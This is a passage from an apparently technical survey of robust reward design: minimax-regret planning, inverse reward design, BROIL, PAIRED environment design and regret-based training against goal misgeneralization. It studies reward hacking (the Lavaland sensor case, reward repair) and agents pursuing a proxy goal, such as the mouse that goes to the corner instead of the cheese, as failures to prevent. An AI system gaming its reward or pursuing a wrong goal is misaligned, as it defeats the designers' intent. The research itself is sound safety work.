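Step 3 is the difficult one. For a fixed policy with occupancy measure ρ, the regret under r is the largest value of Σ r(s, a)(ρ′(s, a) − ρ(s, a)) over all rival policies ρ′. This is a maximum of linear functions of r, so it is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the region. If 50 rewards each have their own interval, the region has 2^50 corners, about a million billion. The worst reward for any one rival is easy to find, because it takes its upper limit at state-action pairs the rival visits more often than the fixed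 policy and its lower limit at those the rival visits less often. But the best rival depends on the reward, so the search has to cover both together.

Maximin avoids this problem because a policy's utility is linear in r and involves no rival policy. Regan and Boutilier therefore needed only a pair of linear programmes for their maximin comparison. For regret they used a mixed-integer programme, with a binary variable for every state-action pair, and found it practical only for small problems. Allowing those variables to take fractional values made the search much faster, and the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. However, the faster search can miss the worst reward, so it gives only a lower bound on the minimax regret.

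Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy for uncertain rewards is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Better software is therefore unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether.

Requiring a deterministic policy makes even simpler versions of the problem hard to solve. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a model in which rewards can differ from their expected values in only a limited number of states. Earlier work had shown how to compute the best randomised policy for this model efficiently. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one reward, at the end of the task, can change.

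Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study deterministic policies partly because they are easier for people to check, approve and rehearse. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, they prove that finding one deterministic minimax-regret policy for a finite list of candidate models is NP-hard. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a planning problem. Each state stands for a true-or-false variable, and the policy's action there sets the variable's value. Each clause becomes one candidate model, in which the policy earns a reward of 1 if its settings satisfy the clause. A policy with no regret in any model exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

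The candidate models in this proof differ in their transitions, not their rewards, so the result is compatible with the linear programme for a finite list of rewards. That programme needs each policy to have a single occupancy measure, which it does when the candidates share the same dynamics. In this proof a policy has a separate occupancy measure in each model, so the linear programme does not apply.

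Lutz and colleagues' exact algorithm, KAPS, rules out groups of policies by bounding their regret. With a five-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier integer-programming method. Its advantage over a policy planned for the average of the candidate models varied a great deal. On a taxi problem, the largest regret was 12.5 for KAPS and 35.4 for the average-model policy. On a small machine-maintenance problem where only the costs were uncertain, the figures were 555 and 580.

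### Questions that shrink the set

If even the best policy has too much regret, the remedy is to ask the user for more information. Regan and Boutilier ask "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves the interval. Since people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, the question can also be a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

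The simplest rule is to ask about the state-action pair with the widest reward interval. A wide interval doesn't matter much, though, if neither the current minimax-regret policy nor the adversary's rival policy visits that pair. The preferred rule therefore multiplies each interval's width by how often one of these policies visits the pair, and asks about the pair with the largest product.

In tests on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the visit-weighted rule brought regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the total width of the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. The widest-interval rule reduced the total width to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. A planner can therefore find an optimal policy, and prove that it is optimal, while most of the reward function remains uncertain.

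In a second test, the planner divided computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 state-action pairs. About 200 questions reduced regret almost to zero. These questions covered only 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% when the maximin policy guided the questioning. Because its questions were more informative, the regret-guided procedure even produced better worst-case utilities than the maximin procedure in the random problems, except near the start.

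These results assume that the user always answers correctly. A single wrong answer can remove the true reward from R, and the regret bound then no longer holds. Regan and Boutilier allow an "I'm not sure" response but leave noisy answers to future work.

### The designer's reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt. Her reward function has no penalty for lava because she never thought of it. If the robot takes this proxy reward literally, it may drive straight through lava.

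Inverse reward design treats the proxy as evidence about the intended reward. It assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour, by the intended reward, in the training environment. Let rewards be weighted sums of features, let w be the intended weights, and let φ̃ be the feature totals that a robot would collect in training by following the proxy w̃. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then proportional to exp(β w · φ̃), where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

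P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ(v)) dv.

The integral is over every proxy v the designer could have written, and φ(v) is the feature totals that v would have produced in training.

If the training environment has no lava, the lava total is zero for every possible proxy. The lava weight then multiplies zero in both the numerator and Z, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior, whatever number the designer wrote for lava. The proxy is still informative about the grass and dirt weights because they affect behaviour in training.

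Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One averages over a sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and applies a standard IRL method to them.

They tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid of terrain squares that the robot crosses to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The experiments measured how often the robot's path touched lava, in several versions of the task:

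- In the side-effects version, the robot had a feature for each terrain type, including lava, but had never seen lava in training.
- In the reward-hacking version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- In a more realistic version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The designer set the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist.

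In the first two versions, the robot that used the posterior to plan cautiously avoided the lava much more reliably than the robot that treated the proxy as the true reward. It did about as well with the noisy measurements if the designer's reward was a linear function of them. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava square "target".

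The method depends on the candidate set including a reward close to the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close. Their model also assumes that designers make random errors, not systematic ones.

### Worst-case planning needs a reference point

The Lavaland robot samples several weight vectors from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest score across the samples is highest. Planning for the posterior's average reward would ignore the uncertainty, because the average is a single reward. The robot's maximin choice is sensitive to shifts in the rewards, which here come from the designer's choice of zero point for each feature. That choice is usually arbitrary but can change which path the robot picks.

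The solution is to measure each path against a reference point, under the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The starting state. When the sampled rewards disagree strongly, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- The feature totals from training. The robot then falls back on behaving as it did in training.
- The other paths available on the map, through a quantity that reflects how much reward the map offers under each candidate.

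The training totals worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that a familiar path usually existed. The best choice likely depends on the task.

The planner must also either use one worst-case reward function for the whole path or choose a new one at each step. Choosing at each step is more pessimistic, because there may be no single reward function that is that bad everywhere. Regan and Boutilier reject this approach for regret because it gives the adversary too much power, but it worked substantially better in Lavaland. When the number of samples is limited, the per-step version needs only one sample for each terrain type that gives it a low reward, and these samples can differ. The whole-path version needs a single sample that gives a low reward to all of the terrain types.

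Whichever reference point it uses, a cautious robot can miss good outcomes. If it avoids everything unfamiliar, it will avoid lava but also a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that telling the two apart would require follow-up questions to the designer.

### Averaging the worst cases

Worst-case planning also ignores how likely each candidate is. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway. The paper's method, BROIL, uses a probability distribution over rewards and balances a policy's average utility against its average utility in the worst part of that distribution.

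The average over the worst part is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Let X be the policy's utility when the reward is drawn from the distribution, and let α be a number such as 0.9. CVaR is the mean of X over the worst 1 − α of the probability, so α = 0.9 gives the mean of the worst tenth. A formula that works for any distribution is

CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of [σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)].

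BROIL then chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α(X),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary planning on the average reward. With λ = 0 and α close to 1, BROIL becomes maximin over the sampled rewards.

A later paper gives the example of a robot that can cross a patch of rough ground with an uncertain effect, b, on the robot's score.

| Effect of crossing, b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
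|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Crossing has a mean effect of +5, so a robot that maximises the average will cross. The worst 10% of the probability is split equally between −500 and −40, so CVaR at α = 0.9 is their average, −270. The formula gives the same value at σ = 0, where the expected shortfall is 27 and −27/0.1 = −270.

Suppose going around the patch gives a return of −20 under every reward. BROIL scores crossing at 5λ − 270(1 − λ) and the detour at −20, so it crosses only if λ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Maximin takes the detour. If the probability of −500 falls to 0.0005 and the probability removed from it moves to b = 0, the CVaR of crossing rises to −22.5, and BROIL crosses if λ is above about 0.05. Maximin still takes the detour, because −500 remains possible.

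Another common measure, the value at risk, is the cut-off at which the worst tenth ends. Here it is 0, and it would still be 0 if the −500 were −5,000, because it doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below the cut-off are. It is also NP-hard to optimise. CVaR avoids both problems. For a finite sample of rewards, BROIL is a linear programme over occupancy measures, like the one for minimax regret but with σ as an extra variable. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states on a laptop in a few hundred seconds.

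BROIL can define X as the policy's utility, but then the chosen policy depends on each reward's arbitrary zero point, as in Lavaland. It can also define X as the policy's utility minus the demonstrator's under the same reward, which cancels any constant added to that reward. This second version resembles Syed and Schapire's game, but it averages over the worst cases instead of using only the single worst case.

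The choice changed the path taken in a small grid of white and red cells, where the one demonstration crossed only white cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior. With λ = 0, the plain version took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a long route crosses many of them. The version that measured performance relative to the demonstrator avoided red cells completely, because the demonstrator had avoided them.

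On this grid, BROIL had a better average and CVaR than both a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's method and a standard IRL method. But the comparison used the same posterior BROIL had optimised under, so BROIL was bound to do well. The results show how much worse the other methods do if the posterior is right, but don't test that assumption.

In another test, a factory had to decide when to replace ageing machine parts, with the costs uncertain. The policy optimized for average costs never replaced any parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, the policy sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages of wear and always replaced them in the fourth. Intermediate settings reduced average performance slightly but greatly improved the worst cases.

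### BROIL with neural-network policies

The linear programme needs a complete model of an environment with a finite number of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, the source of the rough-ground example, remove this requirement with a version called PG-BROIL. In each round it runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward, and finds σ, the boundary of the worst cases. It then improves the policy on a weighted mixture of the rewards, in which reward r_i has the weight

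P(r_i) · [λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the policy's utility under r_i is at most σ, or λ otherwise].

The rewards on which the policy currently does badly therefore get more weight, and the weights change as the policy improves. Using extra rewards takes more computation but no extra data from the environment.

Two of the experiments inferred rewards from a few ranked pairs of demonstrations. TrashBot used three pairs, and its robot had to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border area. Reacher used five pairs, and its robot arm had to touch a target. At test time, a region that the Reacher demonstrations never entered sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

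| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey area | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The average-reward method is the most informative comparison because it inferred its distribution over rewards in the same way. In TrashBot, the average reward gave about as much credit for being in the white central area as for collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many of the candidate rewards gave the white area a negative weight. A policy that had to do reasonably well under those rewards could not do so by waiting there, so it collected rubbish.

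In Reacher, the demonstrations gave no information about the unknown region, and the candidate weights for it ranged from −1 to +1. The average weight happened to be positive, so a policy that maximized the average reward often moved the arm into the region, while PG-BROIL mostly kept it out. On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while no other method averaged above 1.7.

These differences are large, but Javed and colleagues reported the best value of λ for TrashBot and Boxing, and a real user would have to choose λ without seeing the results. The Reacher and Boxing experiments also used only three training runs per method, and the scores varied widely. Training could become unstable when λ was close to zero. In the rough-ground task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse on both the average and CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, even though CVaR was its only objective.

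All these results depend on the probabilities. For a feature that never appears in the evidence, the posterior is close to the prior, so the prior determines how cautious the policy is. In the rough-ground example, moving 5% of the probability away from −500 reversed the decision for most values of λ.

### Asking for better evidence

Several methods gather better information about the reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let a designer write a separate reward for each training environment, treat each one as independent evidence, and multiply the likelihoods to get one posterior. Across user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, people took 51.4% less time than when they wrote one reward for all the environments, and the resulting plans had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The robot planned for the posterior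 average, so the gain did not come from hedging. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

A robot can also look for situations in which its reward is likely to fail. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot keeps a distribution over possible intended rewards and picks the environment where the designer's response should reduce its uncertainty most. The designer then writes a reward that works there. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments faster than the alternatives. The method works best when the environments available during development cover the ones the car will meet later.

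*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), starts from a proxy reward that may produce very bad behaviour, and learns a correction g to add to it. In each round, a person compares trajectories from the policy trained on the current reward with trajectories from a reference policy. The correction has to explain the person's preferences, subject to two penalties:

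- If the original proxy ranked a pair correctly, the penalty discourages any correction to either trajectory.
- If it ranked the pair wrongly, the penalty discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory, so the method mostly lowers the reward of the other one.

This suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too much, which is how most reward hacking arises. Both penalties fade over time in case the proxy has other faults.

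They tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small grid world, with preferences simulated from the true reward. In all four, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, by the end of training, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. But it produces a single corrected reward and doesn't protect against any errors that remain. On the insulin task, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made the policy worse.

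Real people are less consistent than simulated ones. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people to choose between possible results of a US heart allocation policy. Each option listed six outcomes, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. If w is the vector of weights a person gives these outcomes, preferring option x to option y implies that w · (x − y) is positive, which rules out some possible values of w. People needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

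In simulations, their method needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method to recover the weights to a given accuracy. However, a regret-based method does not need to recover weights that would not change the decision. When the 26 participants answered ten more questions, the weights inferred for each person predicted 75.8% of their answers, or 91.2% with some allowance for close calls.

Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged everyone's weights and trained an allocation policy on the result. In a simulation of April to December 2019, it achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simple rule of giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years reached 92%. The averaged weights are a fixed mixture of 26 rewards, which makes sense if the aim is to maximise the group's total utility but doesn't protect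 a participant whose values are far from the average. Asking participants more questions will not remove their disagreements.

### Hedging compared with asking

If the delivery robot cannot find out which reward is correct, the lowest regret it can guarantee is 20/7, or about 2.86. If it can ask, and the answer is always right, it chooses A or C accordingly and has no regret. Asking is therefore worth up to 2.86 units of utility to a robot that minimizes worst-case regret.

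If the answer is wrong, the robot's regret is 8 when r1 is correct and 5 when r2 is. With an error rate e, its largest expected regret is 8e. This is lower than the 2.86 from hedging with no answer when e is less than 5/14, or about 36%, so even a fairly unreliable answer can help. A robot that knows the error rate can often do better by treating the answer as evidence and hedging against the remaining uncertainty.

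Lutz and colleagues consider organisations that learn which model is correct only just before they act. That is too late to plan a new policy, because they must train staff or get approval in advance. Such an organisation can prepare k policies and pick the best one once it knows the correct model. KAPS divides the candidate models into k groups and finds a minimax-regret policy for each group.

On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret the most. Two policies were enough to remove all regret with six candidate models of a power-management system, and also with seven layouts of a frozen lake. This suggests that a few well-chosen policies can provide most of the benefit of adapting to the true model, as long as someone can identify that model in time.

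Asking people works only if they can recognise the relevant situation and judge it. Nobody can ask Lavaland's designer about lava until something reveals that lava exists. Until then, the robot has to be cautious, but its uncertainty can at least indicate when to stop and ask.

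## Protagonist and antagonist in choosing training environments

Computing a policy's regret exactly requires the best rival policy, which is impractical to find in most large problems. A practical substitute is to train a second policy and use its score instead. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) did this with a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). PAIRED varies the environment and keeps the reward function fixed. PAGAR later adopted PAIRED's two policies but had the adversary vary the reward instead.

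### Environments with free parameters

The developer of a navigation robot cannot list every floor plan the robot will meet, but can write a simulator in which the positions of the walls and the goal are free parameters. Each setting θ of these parameters is a level. Unsupervised environment design is the problem of choosing training levels automatically, based on how the policy currently behaves.

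Dennis and colleagues match the main approaches to choosing training levels with the classical decision criteria, where levels take the place of candidate rewards. Domain randomisation draws levels at random, which maximises the average score. Minimax training selects the levels where the policy scores lowest, which corresponds to the maximin criterion. PAIRED is designed to minimise the maximum regret, which is the gap between the policy's score on a level and the score of the best policy for that level.

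They argue for regret with two small examples. In the first, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects A because its worst score is higher, although A's largest regret is 100 and B's is only 1. In the second, one policy scores 75 on all five levels, while each of five rivals scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. The rivals have a higher average, 80, but their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the policy that always scores 75.

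The general theorem assumes that scores divide into successes and failures, that scores within each group vary by less than the gap between the groups, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Under these assumptions, minimax regret selects such a policy. However, the theorem applies to expected scores. A learner that picked one of the five rivals at random would average 80 on every level, a regret of only 20, but would still fail one run in five.

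### The three-player loop

PAIRED trains an adversary, a protagonist and an antagonist together. Each round goes as follows.

1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
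4. The adversary's update raises this estimate. The antagonist's update raises the antagonist's score, and the protagonist's update raises the protagonist's.

The two policies can train on the ordinary reward or on the difference between their scores. Both choices have the same optimum on a given level, because neither policy controls the other's score. Dennis and colleagues found that the ordinary reward led to more complex behaviour in their mazes, probably because random variation in the other policy's score makes the difference noisy. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED with both policies training on the ordinary reward.

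If the adversary were trained only to lower the protagonist's score, its simplest solution would be to wall off the goal. The protagonist would then score zero whatever it did and learn nothing. Under PAIRED's objective, the adversary gets no reward for walling off the goal, because the antagonist scores zero as well.

The objective favours easy levels at first. In these mazes, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the estimated regret for a maze that the protagonist fails is 0.964 if the antagonist solves it in 10 steps, but 0.64 if the antagonist needs 100. The adversary therefore does best by choosing the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and has to find harder ones as the protagonist improves.

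### The maze results and what came after

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained policies on unseen mazes designed by people. Each agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid. PAIRED's protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Policies from minimax training solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and policies from domain randomisation solved neither. On a simulated hopping robot, a full-strength minimax adversary drove the score to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task feasible.

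These results made regret a standard objective for choosing levels, but other methods soon outperformed PAIRED. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) retrained PAIRED on mazes with at most 25 blocks and tested it on twelve other mazes. It solved 24% on average, while Robust PLR (prioritized level replay) solved 64%. Robust PLR generates random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains only on the stored ones.

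Mediratta and colleagues traced much of the gap to the adversary, which must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any feedback and tends to produce a narrow range of levels. Adding a bonus for randomness raised PAIRED's average to 45%. Having the protagonist also imitate the antagonist raised it to 59%, but imitation alone lowered PAIRED's average to 18%.

The imitation was a response to a failure in a car-racing task, where the protagonist fell behind early and never recovered. The adversary could earn a high reward with very simple tracks, because the antagonist drove them well and the protagonist did not. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive round a simple circular track. So an easy level that exposes a policy's weakness does not always help the policy overcome it.

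### A weak antagonist hides regret

The difference between the two scores equals the true regret only if the antagonist plays the level optimally. For example, if the best possible score is 1 and both agents score 0.3, the estimated regret is zero but the true regret is 0.7.

Dennis and colleagues prove two results about the game's equilibria, where no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. At an equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Otherwise, the adversary would switch to a level where the protagonist did worse, and the protagonist could gain by copying the antagonist. This guarantee is weak because the protagonist can still be useless at an equilibrium. If both policies fail on every level and the adversary always builds an unsolvable one, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

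The stronger result rules out such cases by also requiring that the adversary and the antagonist could not gain by changing strategies together. The protagonist is then a minimax-regret policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that if the rewards also separate success from failure as described above, this policy must be able to solve every solvable level. Training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

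Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that once the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can no longer push the protagonist forward. Their remedy drops the fixed roles and treats whichever policy did better on a level as the antagonist. The regret estimate becomes

max(R_A, R_P) − (R_A + R_P)/2,

which is half the gap between the two scores. The weaker policy always has something to catch up with, but the estimate is still zero if both get stuck in the same place. Gur and colleagues reported large gains on web tasks such as form filling, where they also penalised the adversary for building complex sites that the agents could not handle. Dennis and colleagues had tried the same flexible roles in mazes and found them worse than a fixed antagonist, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

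Other methods estimate regret without an antagonist. *TRACED* (2025) describes the two usual formulas. Positive value loss measures how far the policy's results exceeded its own predictions. MaxMC compares those predictions with the highest score so far on the same level. If no run has found a good solution, MaxMC underestimates regret, which also happens when an antagonist is weak.

### Regret that no policy can remove

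Even a perfect estimate of regret can misdirect training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm. A policy that goes left with probability p has regret 2(1 − p) in the first maze and 2p in the second, so its regret is at least 1 in at least one of them.

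Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where the most an agent can earn is 0.9. Once the policy guesses left or right with equal probability, its regret is 1 in the T-mazes and at most 0.9 in any ordinary maze. The adversary then builds only T-mazes, where the policy can't improve any further. A policy that guesses this way in the T-mazes but stands still in every ordinary maze is a minimax-regret policy, even though another policy guesses equally well and solves all the ordinary mazes.

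Beukman and colleagues' answer is to keep playing after the game has settled.

1. Solve the ordinary minimax-regret game and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour for every history of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
3. Play the game again on the remaining levels, changing the policy only for other histories.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

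They call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret policy. They prove that the overall worst-case regret never rises, and that each round either lowers the largest regret on the levels not yet used or leaves it unchanged. The frozen behaviour can still limit the policy's performance on a later level that begins the same way as an earlier one.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure with a few rounds of Robust PLR. One test had 64 levers, of which one gave a reward of 1 and the others gave −1. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct. In the rest it could not, and the rewards and penalties were ten times larger. Guessing in these hidden levels has an expected score of about −9.7, and the best possible score is 10, so the regret is 19.7. Pulling a wrong lever when the correct one is visible has a regret of only 2. Robust PLR therefore trained its agent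 almost entirely on the hidden levels, and the agent did badly when it could see the answer. The agent trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain irreducible regret. They say it has caused few problems on earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate to detect it. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories each set of levels can produce, which is rarely practical in a large environment.

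Another option is to choose levels that the policy sometimes solves but has not mastered, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does. That would not help with the T-mazes, since a policy that guesses solves them half the time.

### A wrong goal that works in almost every training level

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) apply regret-based training to goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

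The study compares a true goal R with a proxy goal R̃. Training always uses R. The proxy goal only describes what the policy might learn, unlike a proxy reward, which a designer trains on. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best score under R. A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

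Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the theorems allow an error of ε. With scores between 0 and 1, they are:

- Maximum expected value: if α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average training score and yet, at deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than βC short under the true one.
- Minimax expected regret: every policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is within ε of the best score on any deployment distribution over the same levels.

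The proof for the average uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average training loss is at most α. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.001 in training, well below ε, but more than 0.5 at deployment. The proof for regret assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. Some policy then has zero regret on every level, so any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.

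The converse of the second theorem also holds. A policy within ε of the best score on every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. If the adversary falls short of the largest regret by η, the bound grows by only η. If the policy cannot see the whole level, the bound also grows by the difference between the irreducible regret of the worst levels and that of the deployment levels. Beukman and colleagues address this problem.

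The comparison somewhat favors the regret objective, because coming within 0.01 of the best score on the worst level is much harder than doing so on average. In this example, training on the average objective would also exclude a policy that fails on every distinguishing level, but only if training came within αC = 0.0005 of the best score. The theorems show that the average objective is weaker when distinguishing levels are rare, while the regret objective is unaffected, provided that the adversary can find those levels.

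### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
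| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate because walls sometimes cut off the cheese or a chest. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with shares of 0 and 1 as reference points. The main test of each trained policy used new levels from the distinguishing generator.

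The study compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, Robust PLR and ACCEL. ACCEL also makes small random edits to its stored levels, and in the main experiments these edits could copy a distinguishing level but not create one. The study ran each regret-based method with two estimates of regret. One subtracted the policy's latest average score on a level from the highest score so far on that level. The other replaced the highest score so far with the true best score, computed by a graph algorithm. None of the methods had an antagonist, so the study tested PAIRED's objective but not its way of estimating regret.

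Domain randomisation needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to learn the true goal in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best scores was highly robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. When domain randomisation failed, its policies still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy goal, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failing to learn.

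A regret-based run took nearly twice as long as one with domain randomisation, because it has to score levels as well as train on them. But in the dish task, domain randomisation still failed after 1.5 billion steps at low shares where most regret-based methods had succeeded within 200 million.

Regret-based training fell short in several ways:

- In the chest task, ACCEL with estimated best scores did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so a run rarely gets a high score by luck, and the estimate misses the regret there.
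- Every method had some share below which it failed, except ACCEL with the true best scores. With no distinguishing levels in training, all of them failed unless ACCEL's edits could create some.
- Maps of individual policies in the corner task showed blind spots, cheese positions that the mouse handled badly even after regret-based training.

The dish task also depends on a deliberate bias. The agent's input encoded the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input encoded the dish only once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares.

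Maximin training, in which the adversary looks for low scores instead of high regret, failed when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored corner levels were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the levels that the non-distinguishing generator produced. The resulting policies did badly even on levels where both goals agree.

If no available level separates the goals, choosing between levels cannot help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training under it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing the training pipeline is enough to predict what an agent will do, comparing more than 100 pipelines and testing each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

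### Varying the environment and varying the reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal on the distinguishing levels. This holds for the mouse, because reaching the cheese earns a reward wherever the cheese is. The adversary only has to move the cheese for the reward function to penalise a mouse that goes to the corner.

The Lavaland designer's reward had no penalty for lava, so new levels would not have helped. An adversary could fill the training maps with lava, but a robot that walked around it would take a longer path and might earn less by the designer's reward. Its regret would then be positive, and training would teach it to walk straight through. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in rare situations, but they leave methods that treat the true goal as uncertain in those situations to future work. Cao and colleagues showed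 that observing a demonstrator in a second environment can narrow down the reward, but levels from a simulator come without demonstrations.

When the adversary varies the reward instead, the environment stays fixed and the policy cannot observe which reward is correct, so it usually cannot achieve zero regret. Like the two T-mazes, the delivery robot's two rewards require different behaviour but look the same to the robot, which cannot get its largest regret below 20/7.

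Beukman and colleagues' refinement helps little here. It changes the policy only for histories that cannot occur on the hardest levels, and changing the reward doesn't affect which histories can occur. They mention a stricter rule that would break ties by the second-worst regret, then the third-worst, and so on. That rule could still choose between policies that are equally good on the worst reward.

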